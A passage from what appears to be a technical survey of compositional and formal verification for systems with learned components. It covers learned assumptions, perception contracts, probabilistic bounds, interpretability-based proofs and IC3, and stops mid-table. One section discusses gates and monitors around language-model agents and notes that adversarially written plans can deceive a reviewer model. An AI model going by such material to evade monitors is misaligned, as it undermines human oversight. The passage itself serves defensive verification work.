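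Smaller interfaces give smaller assumptions. In another example, a server grants two clients exclusive use of a resource. The learned assumption has eight states when its interface includes all eight actions that the clients and the server share, but only three when it includes just the four actions for granting and giving up the resource. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore start with the few actions that appear in the property and add others only when a false alarm shows they are needed.

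The table compares this version of the method with checking the whole system at once, for the largest systems they tried.

| System | States in the assumption | Time with learning | Time for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 25 | 47 s | 0.8 s |
| User interface, 5 display components, first property | 4 | 6.6 s | 1.2 s |
| User interface, 5 display components, second property | 76 when stopped | Over 30 min | 1.5 s |
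| Mars rover software, 5 users | 12 | 35 s | 28 s |
| Mars rover software, 6 users | 14 | 92 s | Out of memory |

Checking the whole system was faster than learning in 15 of the 16 cases compared, which include smaller versions of the same systems. The exception was the rover software with six users, where only learning produced an answer. Learning compared better on memory use as the systems grew. For the petrol station and the user interface, Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose properties on which learning had performed badly before. On the other hand, they picked a good order for the components in advance, by trying all the orders where that was feasible.

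### Does splitting beat checking the whole?

The study that identified those difficult properties was also the most thorough test of the idea. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Lori Clarke first reported it in 2006 and published a journal version, *Breaking up is hard to do*, in 2008. They took a set of systems and properties, divided each system into two parts in every possible way, and learned the assumptions automatically. They used two verifiers and increased the number of repeated processes to see how large a system each approach could handle.

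Splitting systems into components made it possible to verify larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The 2006 paper called this result preliminary but said it raised doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning. The journal version still describes the results as discouraging, though useful for directing further research.

This is strong evidence because splitting had a better chance of working in the study than it would have in practice. A system with n components can be divided into two groups in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, or 511 ways for ten components. Cobleigh and his co-authors tried them all, whereas an engineer would normally have to guess a good one. The study is weaker evidence about splits into many parts, or about assumptions written by a designer who knows the system.

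Păsăreanu and colleagues describe part of the 2006 results more favourably, writing that for most properties of the petrol station and the user interface, learning did better than checking the whole system and needed an assumption with only one state. The two accounts are compatible. If each additional process multiplies the work of both methods by ten, a split that takes one-hundredth of the work can handle only two more processes.

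Later work has concentrated on how to divide the system. *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) uses the example of two-phase commit, a protocol that a manager and several databases use to agree whether to commit a transaction. TLC, a widely used model checker, verified the protocol for nine databases in almost ten minutes, generating over 10 million states. With ten databases, it had not finished after an hour and 48 million states. Dardik and colleagues divided the specification into four parts: the databases, the messages, the manager's own state, and the manager's record of which databases are ready. A related compositional method, which combines the parts step by step and simplifies each result, finished in 92 seconds and never handled more than 261,002 states.

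These parts are groups of variables that cut across the protocol's natural division into a manager and databases. Dardik and colleagues' tool regroups such parts automatically and runs several promising groupings in parallel. They describe its performance on a benchmark set of protocols as competitive with TLC, a more modest claim than the example might suggest.

People who write proofs by hand have the same trouble with interfaces. In an experience report quoted by Donaldson, the team behind seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, wrote that "interfaces are rarely small or stable". The team divided the proof among its members, but had to structure it for that purpose.

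### A braking example

A car with one learned component has a much clearer dividing line than most software. Suppose a camera network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle, and a simple controller brakes fully when the estimate falls to 30 m. The car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

The contract for the network is that its estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 m. The contract for the controller and brakes is that the car stops in time, provided the network meets its contract. The proof of the controller's contract is short. When the true distance is 25 m, the estimate is at most 30 m, so the car is already braking or starts to brake at that moment. It needs at most 25 m to stop, so it stops in time.

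An underestimate is harmless here because it only makes the car brake early, but delay reduces the tolerance. If the network delivers an estimate every 0.1 s, the car travels 2 m between estimates, and the tolerance falls from 5 m to 3 m. If the controller must also handle one completely wrong estimate, the tolerance falls to 1 m. The proof also depends on speed and road surface. The car needs 39 m to stop at 25 m/s, and 40 m at 20 m/s on a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s². These conditions belong in the controller's assumption, where an engineer can read and check them.

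The network's contract is as short as the controller's, but it covers every image the camera might produce of any obstacle, in any light or weather. Nobody has a mathematical description of that set of images, so verifiers work with narrower sets, such as "all small changes to this photograph".

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu tried to build a network's contract from regions of its input space. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds if a traffic light is red, and a network classifies the light from camera images. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values, so there are more than 10^4,000,000 possible images, too many to check one by one. Their method groups training images that lie close together and have the same label. For each group, a verifier such as Reluplex tries to prove that the network gives that label to every image in the surrounding region. The contract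 lists the regions for which the proof succeeds. They had previously applied the method to the ACAS Xu networks, starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs, and proved 177 regions safe. For 52 of those regions, the proof ruled out only particular wrong advisories.

For a camera, this leaves a gap between the network's contract, which covers images near certain training images, and the car's property, which concerns red lights on the road. To close the gap, someone would have to show that every picture of a red light falls into a proved region, which is about as hard as the original problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is conditional. They propose a run-time guard that recognises images outside the proved regions and triggers a fail-safe action.

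### Taxiing without a contract for the camera

Five years later, a team that again included all three of them instead left the network out of the analysis. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

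M₁ is the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves, and M₂ is the camera and the network. The analysis lets M₂ produce any estimate at any time. It works backwards from the forbidden states of M₁ to find every estimate that could make an accident unavoidable. The sequences of estimates that remain form the weakest assumption.

Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing right. The only safe command is a left turn. The network may therefore report the correct position and angle, or it may report that the aircraft is in the middle and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight ahead, since all three estimates produce a left turn. This requirement is much weaker than accuracy, and it is based on what the system needs rather than a guess about what the network should do. The team's industrial partner used such requirements to help specify what the network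 has to achieve.

The method scaled well because the network communicates with the controller through few values. With three ranges for the distance and three for the angle, M₁ had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 ranges for the distance, and so 303 possible estimates, M₁ had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

That completes half of the rule. The other half requires showing that the camera and network meet the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal proof of this infeasible and instead use the assumption as a run-time monitor, which follows the network's estimates and aborts the run when the assumption doesn't permit their sequence.

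The monitor normally cannot know the aircraft's true position, so it has to work from the estimates alone. It can do this because the model of motion is exact, so the starting position and every command so far determine where the aircraft is. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on that model. In the model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and always goes straight never leaves the taxiway, whatever the camera shows. A real aircraft would drift, so it needs a camera to stay on course.

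The monitor's drawback is that it sometimes stops the aircraft. To estimate how often, the team ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how frequently it confused each range with the others. When the aircraft points well to the right, the published model gives the correct range only 51.6% of the time, "straight ahead" 37.7% and "left" 10.7%. The probability that the monitor intervenes tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Even a 1% chance of intervention per step leaves only a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without one. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait for a pilot, but a safe way to abort is much harder to find in flight or on a motorway.

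The same group had earlier used the error rates as a model of the camera and network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) puts the measured rates into a probabilistic transition system and calculates the probability that the aircraft stays safe. Because rates from a limited sample may be wrong, it also calculates a confidence interval for that probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead computes an interval for each error rate, dividing the permitted chance of error among all the possible estimates. These intervals account for the size of the sample but not for kinds of images missing from it, such as a snow-covered taxiway when all the pictures show dry tarmac.

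### Contracts with probabilities

A probabilistic contract promises the stated behaviour in at least a certain share of runs. Suppose one component keeps its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂. Both contracts then hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

because the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the two failure chances. This is the union bound, and it is valid even if the failures are related. Two components that are 99% and 98% reliable give a bound of 97%. A hundred components that are each 99% reliable give a bound of zero.

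Long runs weaken such a contract in the same way. If a camera network breaks its contract with probability 10^−4 at each step, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure in 10^4 steps is 10^4 × 10^−4 = 1, which guarantees nothing. At ten images per second, 10^4 steps take about 17 minutes. The actual probability would be 63% if failures were independent, and could be as low as 10^−4 if any run with one failure had a failure at every step. The union bound covers the worst case, where no run has more than one failure.

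To keep the bound at 1% for 17 minutes, the failure chance per step would have to be 10^−6. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing would take about three million independent images without a failure. Designing the controller to tolerate a single bad estimate, as in the braking example, would help most if failures were independent, since two in a row would then have a probability of only 10^−8. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a network that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next. Multiplying the two probabilities in a proof therefore requires evidence that the failures are independent.

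It is often better to state the contract for a whole run. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this and combines three kinds of evidence about components. For simple program code, the user can supply a proof that Lean checks. For components that nobody can analyse, the tool runs simulations and calculates a lower bound on the share of runs that satisfy the contract. The user can also assume a contract, for instance because a manufacturer guarantees it. The tool combines the contracts and lists the proofs, tests and assumptions on which the final bound depends. If one component changes, the evidence about the others remains valid, which matters for networks that developers retrain often.

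Their main example is also an emergency braking system, with three distance sensors. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser is guaranteed to be accurate in clear weather, and the camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so if the radar and laser are both within the permitted error, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. When the car ahead is wide enough and the weather is clear, as in 35% of the simulated scenarios, accurate perception follows from a proof and the manufacturers' promises. The tool can run all its tests on the other 65%.

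To join the two cases, the tool weights them by how common they are. If perception works with probability p₁ in a share q of scenarios and with probability p₂ in the rest, it works overall with probability

p₁q + p₂(1 − q)

For example, with p₁ = 1, q = 0.35 and p₂ = 0.9, the result is 0.935. The second case study, a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, uses the same idea with satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate.

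| Case | Scenarios that needed no testing | Bound from testing the whole system | Bound from ScenicProver | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

When both methods had eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver's bound allowed a failure rate 36% lower than whole-system testing's for braking and 51% lower for the drone. These reductions are close to the share of scenarios that ScenicProver did not have to test. For braking, it reached a better bound in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. The benefit is only a constant factor, and its size depends on what share of scenarios the assumed guarantees cover.

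Vin and colleagues tested simulated sensors, which add an error to the true distance or position, rather than a perception network. The camera in the braking system adds only a small random error. The guarantees for the radar, the laser and the brakes are assumptions. The results apply to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. A bound of 94.59% allows a failure in about one scenario out of 18, although the true failure rate may be much lower. The study does show how, in some conditions, a designer can avoid needing a contract for a learned component by adding other sensors whose guarantees are easier to defend.

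### Contracts for language-model agents

The assumption for the taxiing system was small because the network could send the controller only a few hundred different values. A language model sends text, which has far more possible values. The number of queries L* needs grows with the number of possible actions times the square of the number of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a ten-state assumption could take on the order of 10 million model-checking runs. A contract for an agent therefore has to group the agent's outputs into a few kinds.

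A small program can enforce some such contracts. Suppose an orchestrator needs the reviewer to answer "approve" or "reject" within a minute. A gate between them can pass on these two answers and replace anything else, including silence, with "reject". An engineer can then prove from a few lines of code that the orchestrator will receive one of the two answers in time. Because the proof depends only on the gate, it holds for any language model, as in the two approaches to agent verification in the previous section. In terms of the basic rule, there is no assumption about the model to prove.

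A contract for the content, such as "the reviewer never approves a plan that deletes customer data", is much harder to give. If plans are lists of commands from a fixed set and only two of them delete data, the gate can check for those two, and this property no longer depends on the reviewer. If a plan can be an arbitrary program, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it deletes data. A gate can still refuse every plan that it can't prove harmless, but it will also refuse some good ones. Without either kind of gate, the reviewer's contract rests on tests, so it is probabilistic and applies only to plans drawn from the same distribution as the tests. It doesn't cover plans that an attacker writes to deceive the reviewer, because those don't come from that distribution.

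Monitoring can guarantee such a contract only if the monitor detects every violation and blocks the action before it takes effect. A log that shows the deletion the next morning may help improve the agent, but the contract has already been broken. The taxiing monitor meets this standard within its model because it can identify dangerous estimates exactly and abort before the controller acts on them.

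Adding a second reviewer may help less than it appears to, because two copies of one model are likely to miss the same harmful plans. If each copy misses 1% of them, the best upper bound on the share that both miss is still 1% without further evidence.

Agents that write programs are the most promising case, because a verifier can check what they deliver. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek, GPT-5 and OLMo3 wrote contracts for C programs in a single attempt, and a verification tool tried to prove that the code met them. The success rates were between 83% and 95%. The models also produced contracts about what the programs compute, which rule-based tools typically do not. A successful proof shows that the code meets the contract, but not that the contract expresses what the developer wanted. If a person has approved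 the contract, a gate can run the verifier on everything the agent submits and accept only code with a valid proof. Every accepted program is then guaranteed to meet the contract, even if the agent that wrote it is unreliable.

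## Splitting a single network into provable parts

Contracts between components worked best when the components exchanged little information, as in the taxiing system, where the camera network could send the controller only a few hundred different estimates. If the same approach worked inside a network, a verifier could prove a short contract for each layer and chain the contracts together. The work might then grow in proportion to the number of layers.

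### Contracts between layers

Programmers choose a module's boundary so that little information crosses it and whatever does has a stated meaning. For example, a sorting function takes a list and returns it in order, and the rest of the program doesn't depend on how the function sorts.

Boundaries between layers are different. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each layer passes on 768 numbers for every token of text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore sends 768,000 numbers from one layer to the next, and nobody has specified what any of them should be. Training adjusted all the layers together, based only on the final output.

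The simplest contract for such a boundary is a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each number. A box is short, but like interval arithmetic, it loses the relations between the numbers. For example, even if two of them are always equal, the proof for the next layer must still cover cases in which they differ.

Adding the equality to the contract would solve that problem. But 768 numbers form 294,528 pairs, and a relation that matters may involve hundreds of numbers at once. An exact contract would describe every combination of values that the earlier layers can produce. For a ReLU network, these combinations form flat-sided pieces, up to one for each on/off pattern, so the contract can become as complex as the network.

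Some relations are easy to keep because the architecture guarantees them. A transformer's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each token, are never negative and always add up to 1. If four weights each lie between 0.1 and 0.6, a box allows a total as high as 2.4. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer kind of set that keeps the total at exactly 1. This makes it possible to certify statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most weight, for a whole region of inputs. The architecture doesn't guarantee relations that arise in training, so a verifier would first have to find them.

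In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) plan to use box contracts for an entire language model. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate one part of a language model using features that people can label, such as "cultivating a pathogen". They compute, one layer at a time, a sound limit on how far the replacement can differ from the original over a region of inputs, mainly for GPT-2 but also for layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

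These results don't yet connect from one layer to the next. Ladner and Althoff construct each layer's region by passing sample texts through the model, so the region may not contain everything the earlier layers can produce. To connect the layers, a verifier would have to show that each block's outputs fit inside the next block's input box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small.

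Enlarging one box also enlarges that block's output, which may require larger boxes in every later block. Ladner and Althoff suggest computing tighter bounds or retraining some of the blocks, and leave both to future work. *BlockCert* (2025) also produces a certified stand-in for each block, but it measures the errors on recorded prompts rather than over a region of inputs.

### Splitting a classifier by class

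*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) divides a classifier by class rather than at layer boundaries. Each component runs from the input to a score for one class. The components exchange nothing until the end, when the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

Their term "decompositionality" means that a trained network allows a split of this kind. The definition has three conditions:

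- Near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can alter the label, the split network disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
- For any two components, the units that both use make up at most a share γ of all the units that either uses.
- Every component leaves out at least a share η of the original units.

Lee and colleagues set these limits at 10%, 50% and 30%. The first condition concentrates on the boundary because labels elsewhere are fairly stable. The other two exclude the trivial solution of using the whole network for every class.

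Their method, SAVED, starts with one copy of the network for each class. It then generates inputs close to the boundary by finding two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. It uses these and ordinary inputs to learn which half of the units to remove from each copy, without changing any weights. Finally, it checks the three conditions, measuring disagreement on the 20% of sample inputs where the original network's top two scores are closest.

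| Network | Task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small (language) | DBPedia-14, 14 classes | 5.2% | 36% | Passed |
| BERT-small (language) | AG News, 4 classes | 21.3% | 40% | Failed |
| ResNet-34 (vision) | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Over 10% | Under 50% | Failed |
| DeiT-small (vision) | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Over 10% | Under 50% | Failed |

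Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their boundaries but vision models frequently do not. The evidence for this contrast is thin, since only one of the two language classifiers passed. Masks for the vision models consistently either preserved the labels but left the components using almost the same units, or separated the components but changed too many labels. Lee and colleagues attribute this to vision models spreading information about each class over many shared features.

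The trade-off also appeared in the language model that passed. Removing individual weights with Wanda, an existing pruning method, reduced disagreement on DBPedia-14 to 1% but raised the overlap to 99%. With SAVED, the component for the hardest class was wrong on about half of its boundary cases, but choosing the highest of 14 scores hid most of these errors.

SAVED tests a sample of inputs and proves nothing about the rest. The 5.2% figure comes from about 14,000 texts, and allowing for sampling error raises it to 6.4%. At that rate, the components could label as many as one boundary text in 16 differently from the original network, so a property proved of the components may be false of the original. An abstraction avoids this problem because it allows everything the original can do.

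The paper's introduction states that decomposition significantly improves the scalability of verification, but the experiments include no verification times, and the conclusion leaves the connection for future work. Any saving could be small for some properties. To prove that one class always scores higher than another, a verifier has to consider two components on the same input. Each component in the DBPedia-14 split has half of the units, and no two overlap by more than 36%, so any two together contain at least 73% of the units.

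### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Another approach is to find out how a network works before deciding where to divide it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of understanding to make proofs shorter.

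Their task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ranged from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to an average accuracy of 99.92%. They then devised 102 proof strategies, each a program that reads a network's weights and computes a lower bound on its true accuracy. The proof consists of the record of that computation and a general argument that the program is sound, so a faster program gives a shorter proof.

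All the networks work in much the same way. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1 in its value, so 40 receives about 12 times as much as 38. Each network therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, and the order of the numbers has little effect.

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. The network answers from the last position. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case fills the other positions with copies of those two numbers or of a single distracting number. If the network is right on the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on sequences that mix several distractors. The number of combinations to check therefore grows with 64^3 instead of 64^4, however long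 the sequence is.

Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They work out the worst case separately for different parts of the network, and some also replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
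| Bound parts separately, with a correction for shared numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without the correction | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores as far as possible | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing computation by another factor of 16 loses 25 points. The correction in the third row matters because two parts of the network can depend on the same number. If a proof finds the worst case for each part separately, it may assume that the number is 5 in one part and 60 in the other. Box contracts between layers lose relations in the same way.

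Gross and colleagues also compared networks at a fixed proof length. The bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern, which suggests that a more accurate understanding gives a better proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations of networks. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

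A bound on average accuracy is a fairly weak safety guarantee. A certified accuracy of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, while the kind of safety property that chip designers prove allows no exceptions.

### Errors without structure

Trained networks follow these algorithms only approximately. Their weights also contain small residues with no apparent pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors or noise. A proof that can't show how these residues combine must allow for the worst case.

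Suppose a neuron receives 768 errors of size 0.01. The worst-case bound on their total is 7.68. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.28, so the bound is about 28 times too large. If the next layer adds another factor of 28, the bound is about 770 times too large after two layers.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern, with a main component about 620 times as strong as the next. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the resulting accuracy bound trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would show how small the error is, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that computation.

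They speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has continued in this direction. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of wide layered networks from their weights, without running them on samples. For networks with random, untrained weights, this takes much less computation than sampling. But an estimate of the average can miss a rare failure that a worst-case proof would have to cover.

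### Harder tasks and larger models

The Max-of-K networks had no ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) included them in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a study of transformers that calculate (a + b) mod 59, the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. The main network has 512 neurons, which fall into groups by the frequency of the waves each one mostly responds to. For most neurons, that one frequency explains over 96% of the variation in their input.

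The neurons in each group together approximate the area under a curve by each contributing one narrow rectangle to a sum. Yip and colleagues used a standard formula for the error of such approximations to bound the error of the neurons' combined output without trying every pair of inputs. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Here, training did produce modules that a proof can use, since each group has a clear function and a bounded error.

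Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) chose a harder task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects, with 120 possible rearrangements and therefore 14,400 pairs. The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer. They certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but could certify no accuracy above zero for about half. Certification took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair.

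Many of the failures happened because the network did not fit the explanation. Some networks, for example, lacked some of the expected neurons. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of two explanations that earlier researchers had published for this kind of network. Their new explanation therefore made a proof possible for the same kind of network, where there had been none.

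Later work moved on to language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) mainly studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories. The researchers describe this model with a crosscoder, a second network that represents the activity of many layers with one shared list of features. This could make the process automatic, because a single procedure would turn any crosscoder into a proof. The proof proceeds layer by layer:

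εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ bounds the difference between the model and the crosscoder's description at layer l, Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier difference, and tₗ is the new error the layer adds. If eight successive steps can each double an error, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to 2.56 even without any new errors. The resulting bound was useless for the whole model, though not for a single layer of neurons. Useful bounds on the accuracy of a complete network therefore still appear to come only from one-layer networks trained on small mathematical tasks.

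Much of the new error in each layer comes from features that share neurons. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU's input and another contributes −2, so the ReLU outputs 1. A proof that treats the features separately gets ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The right answer requires analyzing the two together, and when many features share a neuron, the number of combinations can grow exponentially. In the story model, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total strength of the features there.

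This sharing depends partly on how one describes the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that penalising it while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's share to 80%, without changing the story model itself. The description also became less accurate. Its average reconstruction error rose by only 20%, but in the model's second layer it preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as before. A weaker penalty gave a better compromise. With it, the description retained 63% of its performance when the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% without the penalty. The trade-off between separating the features and describing the model accurately was similar in the larger TinyStories-124M and across the Pythia language models, whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

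### Usable modules or shared neurons

The optimistic view is that training produces usable modules and interpretability will find them. The reason to expect this, according to Yip and colleagues, is that a network that generalises well to new inputs has probably learned a simple algorithm. All 151 Max-of-K networks learned the same algorithm, and the groups of neurons in modular addition reappeared in another 150 transformers. Training can also make the parts easier to verify. When Ladner and Althoff retrained a replacement network for layer 6 of GPT-2 with verification in mind, the certified limit on its error fell by about 90%. The Alignment Research Center is still looking for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, a search its executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

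The pessimistic view is that features share neurons and that the many small interactions between them add up until the bound is worthless. This happened in the story model, and SAVED found similar sharing in both vision models. Further evidence comes from GPT-2, where the replacement networks that Ladner and Althoff examined became less accurate in later layers. Attacks found inputs with large real errors, so loose bounds were not the only cause of the inaccuracy. Even after retraining, a proof could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. Part of the cause is that GPT-2 itself is unstable. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

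The best evidence for modules comes from tasks with a known mathematical solution, where researchers had a good idea of what to look for, and nobody has such a solution for writing a story. But a failed proof does not show that a network lacks modules, since proofs about the networks that combine rearrangements also failed until someone found a better explanation.

But a proof must also account for whatever the modules leave out. If a module explains 99% of what a group of neurons does, the proof still has to bound the other 1%, and a large model has many such remainders. Interpretability could therefore help people understand a model well without giving them a useful worst-case guarantee. The guarantee also requires either a short argument that the remainders stay small when combined, or a network whose remainders are so small that even their worst combination does no harm.

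## Proofs about behaviour over many steps

Most proofs about networks so far concern a single pass through the network. But a controller may run its network ten times a second for hours, and an agent may call a language model hundreds of times. A verifier can follow such a loop step by step, as bounded model checking does, but only for a limited number of steps. The alternative is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and that the system can't leave in any step. If the set contains no bad state, the system is safe for as long as it runs.

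### One check for unlimited time

Consider a system whose state is a single number:

x′ = 0.5x + u, with u anywhere between −1 and 1

Suppose a system starts at x = 0 and replaces x with 0.5x + u at each step, where u can be any number from −1 to 1. The property to prove is that x never exceeds 3. Computing the possible values of x step by step gives the ranges [−1, 1], [−1.5, 1.5], [−1.75, 1.75] and so on. The range grows at every step, so this computation never reaches a fixed point. An invariant avoids this problem. If x is in the interval [−2, 2], then 0.5x lies between −1 and 1, and adding u gives a number between −2 and 2 again. The interval contains 0 and nothing above 3, so the property holds however long the system runs.

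Often the property is true but not inductive. The three-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 never reaches 7. But "the value is not 7" fails the test, because 5, which the counter also never reaches, satisfies it and steps to 7. The hard part is finding a set that passes the test and excludes the bad value. Here the set of even numbers does both, and it works just as well for the 64-bit counter.

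### How IC3 builds an invariant

In 2003 Kenneth McMillan showed how to extract approximate sets of reachable states from a solver's proofs about an unrolled circuit. An algorithm called IC3 then removed the unrolling. It comes from Aaron Bradley of the University of Colorado, and Bradley, in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, describes how it assembles an invariant from many small clauses. On the three-bit counter it works like this:

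1. A solver looks for a state that satisfies the property and can step to a bad one. It finds 5, which is 101 in binary.
2. IC3 tries to exclude more than this one state. It drops bits from the description 101 for as long as the remaining clause holds initially and survives every step. Only the last bit has to stay, so the clause becomes "the last bit is 0".
3. IC3 adds the clause to the property and repeats the search. No allowed state can now step to 7, so the proof is complete.

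That one clause excludes half of all states. In the 64-bit counter it would exclude 2^63 of them.

Many clauses hold only in combination with others. IC3 therefore keeps a series of sets of states. The i-th set contains every state that the circuit can reach within i steps, and usually many more. IC3 accepts a clause for one of these sets if no state in the set that satisfies the clause can step to a state that violates it. When two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of that set, so it is an inductive invariant. If a chain of predecessors of a bad state instead leads back to an initial state, IC3 has found a real bug.

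Bradley's *Understanding IC3* discusses the algorithm in light of advice from a textbook by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. They recommended proving a series of modest facts, each relying on the earlier ones, rather than searching for one fact strong enough to complete the proof by itself. Model checkers had mostly looked for the single strong fact, by computing the full set of reachable states.

IC3 was a turning point because each solver query covers one step of the circuit, however long the behaviour being checked. In the 2010 hardware model checking competition it came third, just behind two mature, carefully tuned systems. *Property Directed Reachability with Word-Level Abstraction*, by Ho, Mishchenko and Brayton, says IC3 has since become the key method for proving properties of circuits over unlimited time, though it can be inefficient on designs with heavy arithmetic.

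That weakness matters for neural networks, which consist almost entirely of weighted sums. A clause is a condition that at least one of several bits has a certain value. Clauses suit control logic such as "the lock is free or process 2 holds it", but they are poorly suited to sums. Stating that more than half of 50 bits are on, using clauses over those bits alone, takes one clause for every choice of 25 bits, or about 126 trillion clauses.

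### How errors compound in a loop

Verifiers for loops with a neural controller have therefore mostly returned to following the system step by step. At each control step, the tool bounds the commands the network can give for the current set of states, then computes a set containing every state the vehicle can reach before the next command. Both results are over-approximations, and the set of states becomes the starting point for the next step. If each step makes that set 10% wider than it should be, it is about 13,800 times too wide after 100 steps.

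Much of this error comes from losing the relation between the state and the command. Suppose the next state is x′ = x + u and the network computes the command u = −0.5x, so the loop halves x at each step. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range for u of −0.5 to 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts x′ between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper bound combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, a command the network gives only when x = −1. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 times as wide as the initial range, while the true range is about a thousand times narrower than the initial range.

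A tool that expresses the command as a function of the state avoids this error. Some error remains because the network is not exactly linear, but a stable loop can keep it bounded. In the first example, u could stand for the verifier's error at each step, which is at most 1. The accumulated error never exceeds 2, because each step halves the error carried over from earlier steps. Errors grow without limit only when the enlargement outweighs the contraction. A loop that brings states 20% closer together at each step can tolerate a 10% enlargement, since 0.8 × 1.1 is less than 1.

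### The 2026 closed-loop competition

An annual friendly competition shows what these tools can currently handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems had at most 12 state variables. The table shows six of the benchmarks. Its last column gives the time of the fastest proof by a tool that modelled the controller as issuing commands at fixed intervals.

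| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Initial set | Control steps | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
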